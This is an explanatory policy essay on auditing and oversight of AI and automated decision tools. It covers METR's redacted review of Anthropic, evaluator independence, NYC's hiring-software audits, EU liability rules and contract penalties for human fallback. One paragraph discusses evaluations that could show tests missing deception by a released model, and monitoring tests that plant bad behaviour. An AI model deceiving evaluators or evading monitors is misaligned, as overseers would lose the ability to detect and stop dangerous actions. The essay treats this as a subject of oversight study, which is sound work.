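Redaction has already limited what the public can learn. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a wider right than the one it had announced that month. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning.

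Independence is a separate problem. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the two companies choose their own evaluators and had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke its access, and that some METR staff have social ties to AI companies that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses these ties and says it is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it model access and credits.

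METR's published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it does not simply approve what the company writes. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models in use in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Gyges is still right that METR lacks authority, since Anthropic can ask it to leave. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company also declined to submit its latest model for testing to a leading AI safety institute run by the British government.

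These arrangements could support a limited finding on deception. For example, Transluce could show that OpenAI's tests miss a kind of deception by a released model. It could not publish the same finding about an internal model, though OpenAI's safety and security committee will receive the full report. The published plans are less suited to a finding on human control, which would require testing whether staff notice a dangerous action and stop it in time. METR's planned second project at OpenAI, a test of the company's monitoring, comes closest. If METR plants bad behaviour and records what the monitors catch, it will have run a version of the seeded-error test, but that would not show whether anyone acts on the alerts.

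### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how little a duty to audit can achieve if hardly anyone enforces it. Since July 2023 the city has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, and divides each rate by the highest. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.2 has met its duty to audit, although it may face a discrimination claim.

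In *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some use no such tool and the rest can decide for themselves whether the law covers theirs. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that a recruiter weighs the score among other things, and the law does not require anyone to check this.

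In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The responsible city department had received only two complaints. It had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The city had relied mainly on complaints, but candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know an employer used. The penalties are small, at up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day counts as a separate violation.

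### What follows a failed audit

Failing a private audit is not an offence in itself. If officers miss six of the 181 seeded errors, the bank has broken its own clause, but an authority would still have to show that the bank broke the AI Act, for example because the officers lacked the necessary competence.

For a bank's lending tool, the market surveillance authority will usually be the national financial supervisor. Once the duties apply, it can demand documents, order the provider to correct the tool, and have it withdrawn from the market. Providers and deployers that break their duties on high-risk systems risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Misleading an authority carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent.

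A fine does not compensate the applicant. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, as Bauer recounts, and nothing has replaced it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and in some cases it presumes a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive would help a patient injured by an insulin pump, but it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data. An applicant whose only loss was a loan would have to rely on data protection, discrimination or contract law.

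In the United States, consumer protection law can apply to false claims about safeguards even without a special AI law. If a lender advertises that a person checks every decision and its logs show otherwise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat the advertisement as deceptive. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed an inquiry into both companies. The agency reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. An inquiry doesn't establish a violation, but it lets the agency compare the companies' public promises with internal records that an invited evaluator might never see.

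### Making a provider pay if the human fallback is not real

Contracts could also enforce oversight. Suppose the bank hires a firm whose AI assesses complex business loans, and the firm promises that qualified people can take over when the AI fails. The bank can't tell whether this is true from the firm's reports, which look the same either way. A firm with real experts could back its promise by agreeing to pay a large sum if its work fails, a term that a firm without experts could not afford to accept.

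Bauer's September 2026 model examines how large this sum has to be. Let v be the value of the contract and θ the probability that the customer can prove a failure that has occurred. To make the customer whole on average, the promised payment L must satisfy

L ≥ v / θ

If the contract is worth €100,000 and the bank can prove half of all failures, the firm must promise to pay €200,000. If the bank checks the reports with an AI built on the same underlying model as the firm's, and their shared errors reduce the number of failures the bank can prove by a fifth, θ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and the payment must rise to €250,000. The firm must also have the money, through its own capital or insurance, and a court must be willing to enforce the clause.

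Courts often refuse to enforce contractual penalties. Since the UK Supreme Court decided *Cavendish v Makdessi* in 2015, English courts have asked whether a penalty is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party that would receive it. Bauer supposes that keeping human experts available could count as such an interest. This is circular, because customers pay for real fallback only if they expect courts to enforce large enough penalties, and courts recognise the interest only if there is a market for real fallback.

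The model therefore has two stable outcomes for England. Expectations settle at a higher level if people expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the actual loss, and fall back to plain compensation if they expect less. Under plain compensation, no promise is convincing unless customers can prove every failure. Withdrawing insurance for long enough could push the market into this worse outcome, and restoring the insurance would not bring the market back. In the United States and Austria, only plain compensation is stable in the model.

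These results depend on strong assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human fallback as a legitimate interest. The model also assumes that every contract specifies the highest penalty the law might allow. The figure of 1.77 is calibrated to legal sources and hypothetical cases, not market data. A computer has checked part of the model's logic, but this does not show that the assumptions are true. The paper discloses that Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm.

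The paper may be too pessimistic in treating the ability to override as something that neither regulators nor customers can observe well. The bank could observe this ability better by sending the firm seeded errors and counting how many the firm's experts catch. The contract could then set a lower fee for a poor result, and the rule against penalties might not apply to a clause that sets a price. Bauer accepts that parties can draft around the rule, and treats the cost of doing so as the upper limit on the harm from a restrictive doctrine.

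### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Critics of audits argue that a clean report can make a poor control more dangerous, because people stop checking it. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described audits that reassure people by checking an organisation's own control systems instead of its work. For example, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to examine business records or test devices, though they must act on signs that a device may not comply.

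Defenders reply that even a poor audit leaves records that people other than the auditor can use. New York's comptroller was able to expose the department's weak enforcement by repeating an official review. For up to ten years, a declaration of conformity that turns out to be false still shows who took responsibility for it. Legislators can use METR's list of missing evidence to make specific requests.

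The defenders' argument works only if someone else can get the records and has a reason to read them. In the implant case, a patient who sued TÜV argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone, but those papers didn't help her while they stayed in the company's files. The bank should therefore send the auditor's full results, including the missed errors, to its financial supervisor. It should also publish the version, period and scope of the audit next to any claim that its lending is "independently audited", so that a customer can see, for instance, that the audit covered last year's software and only the German branches.
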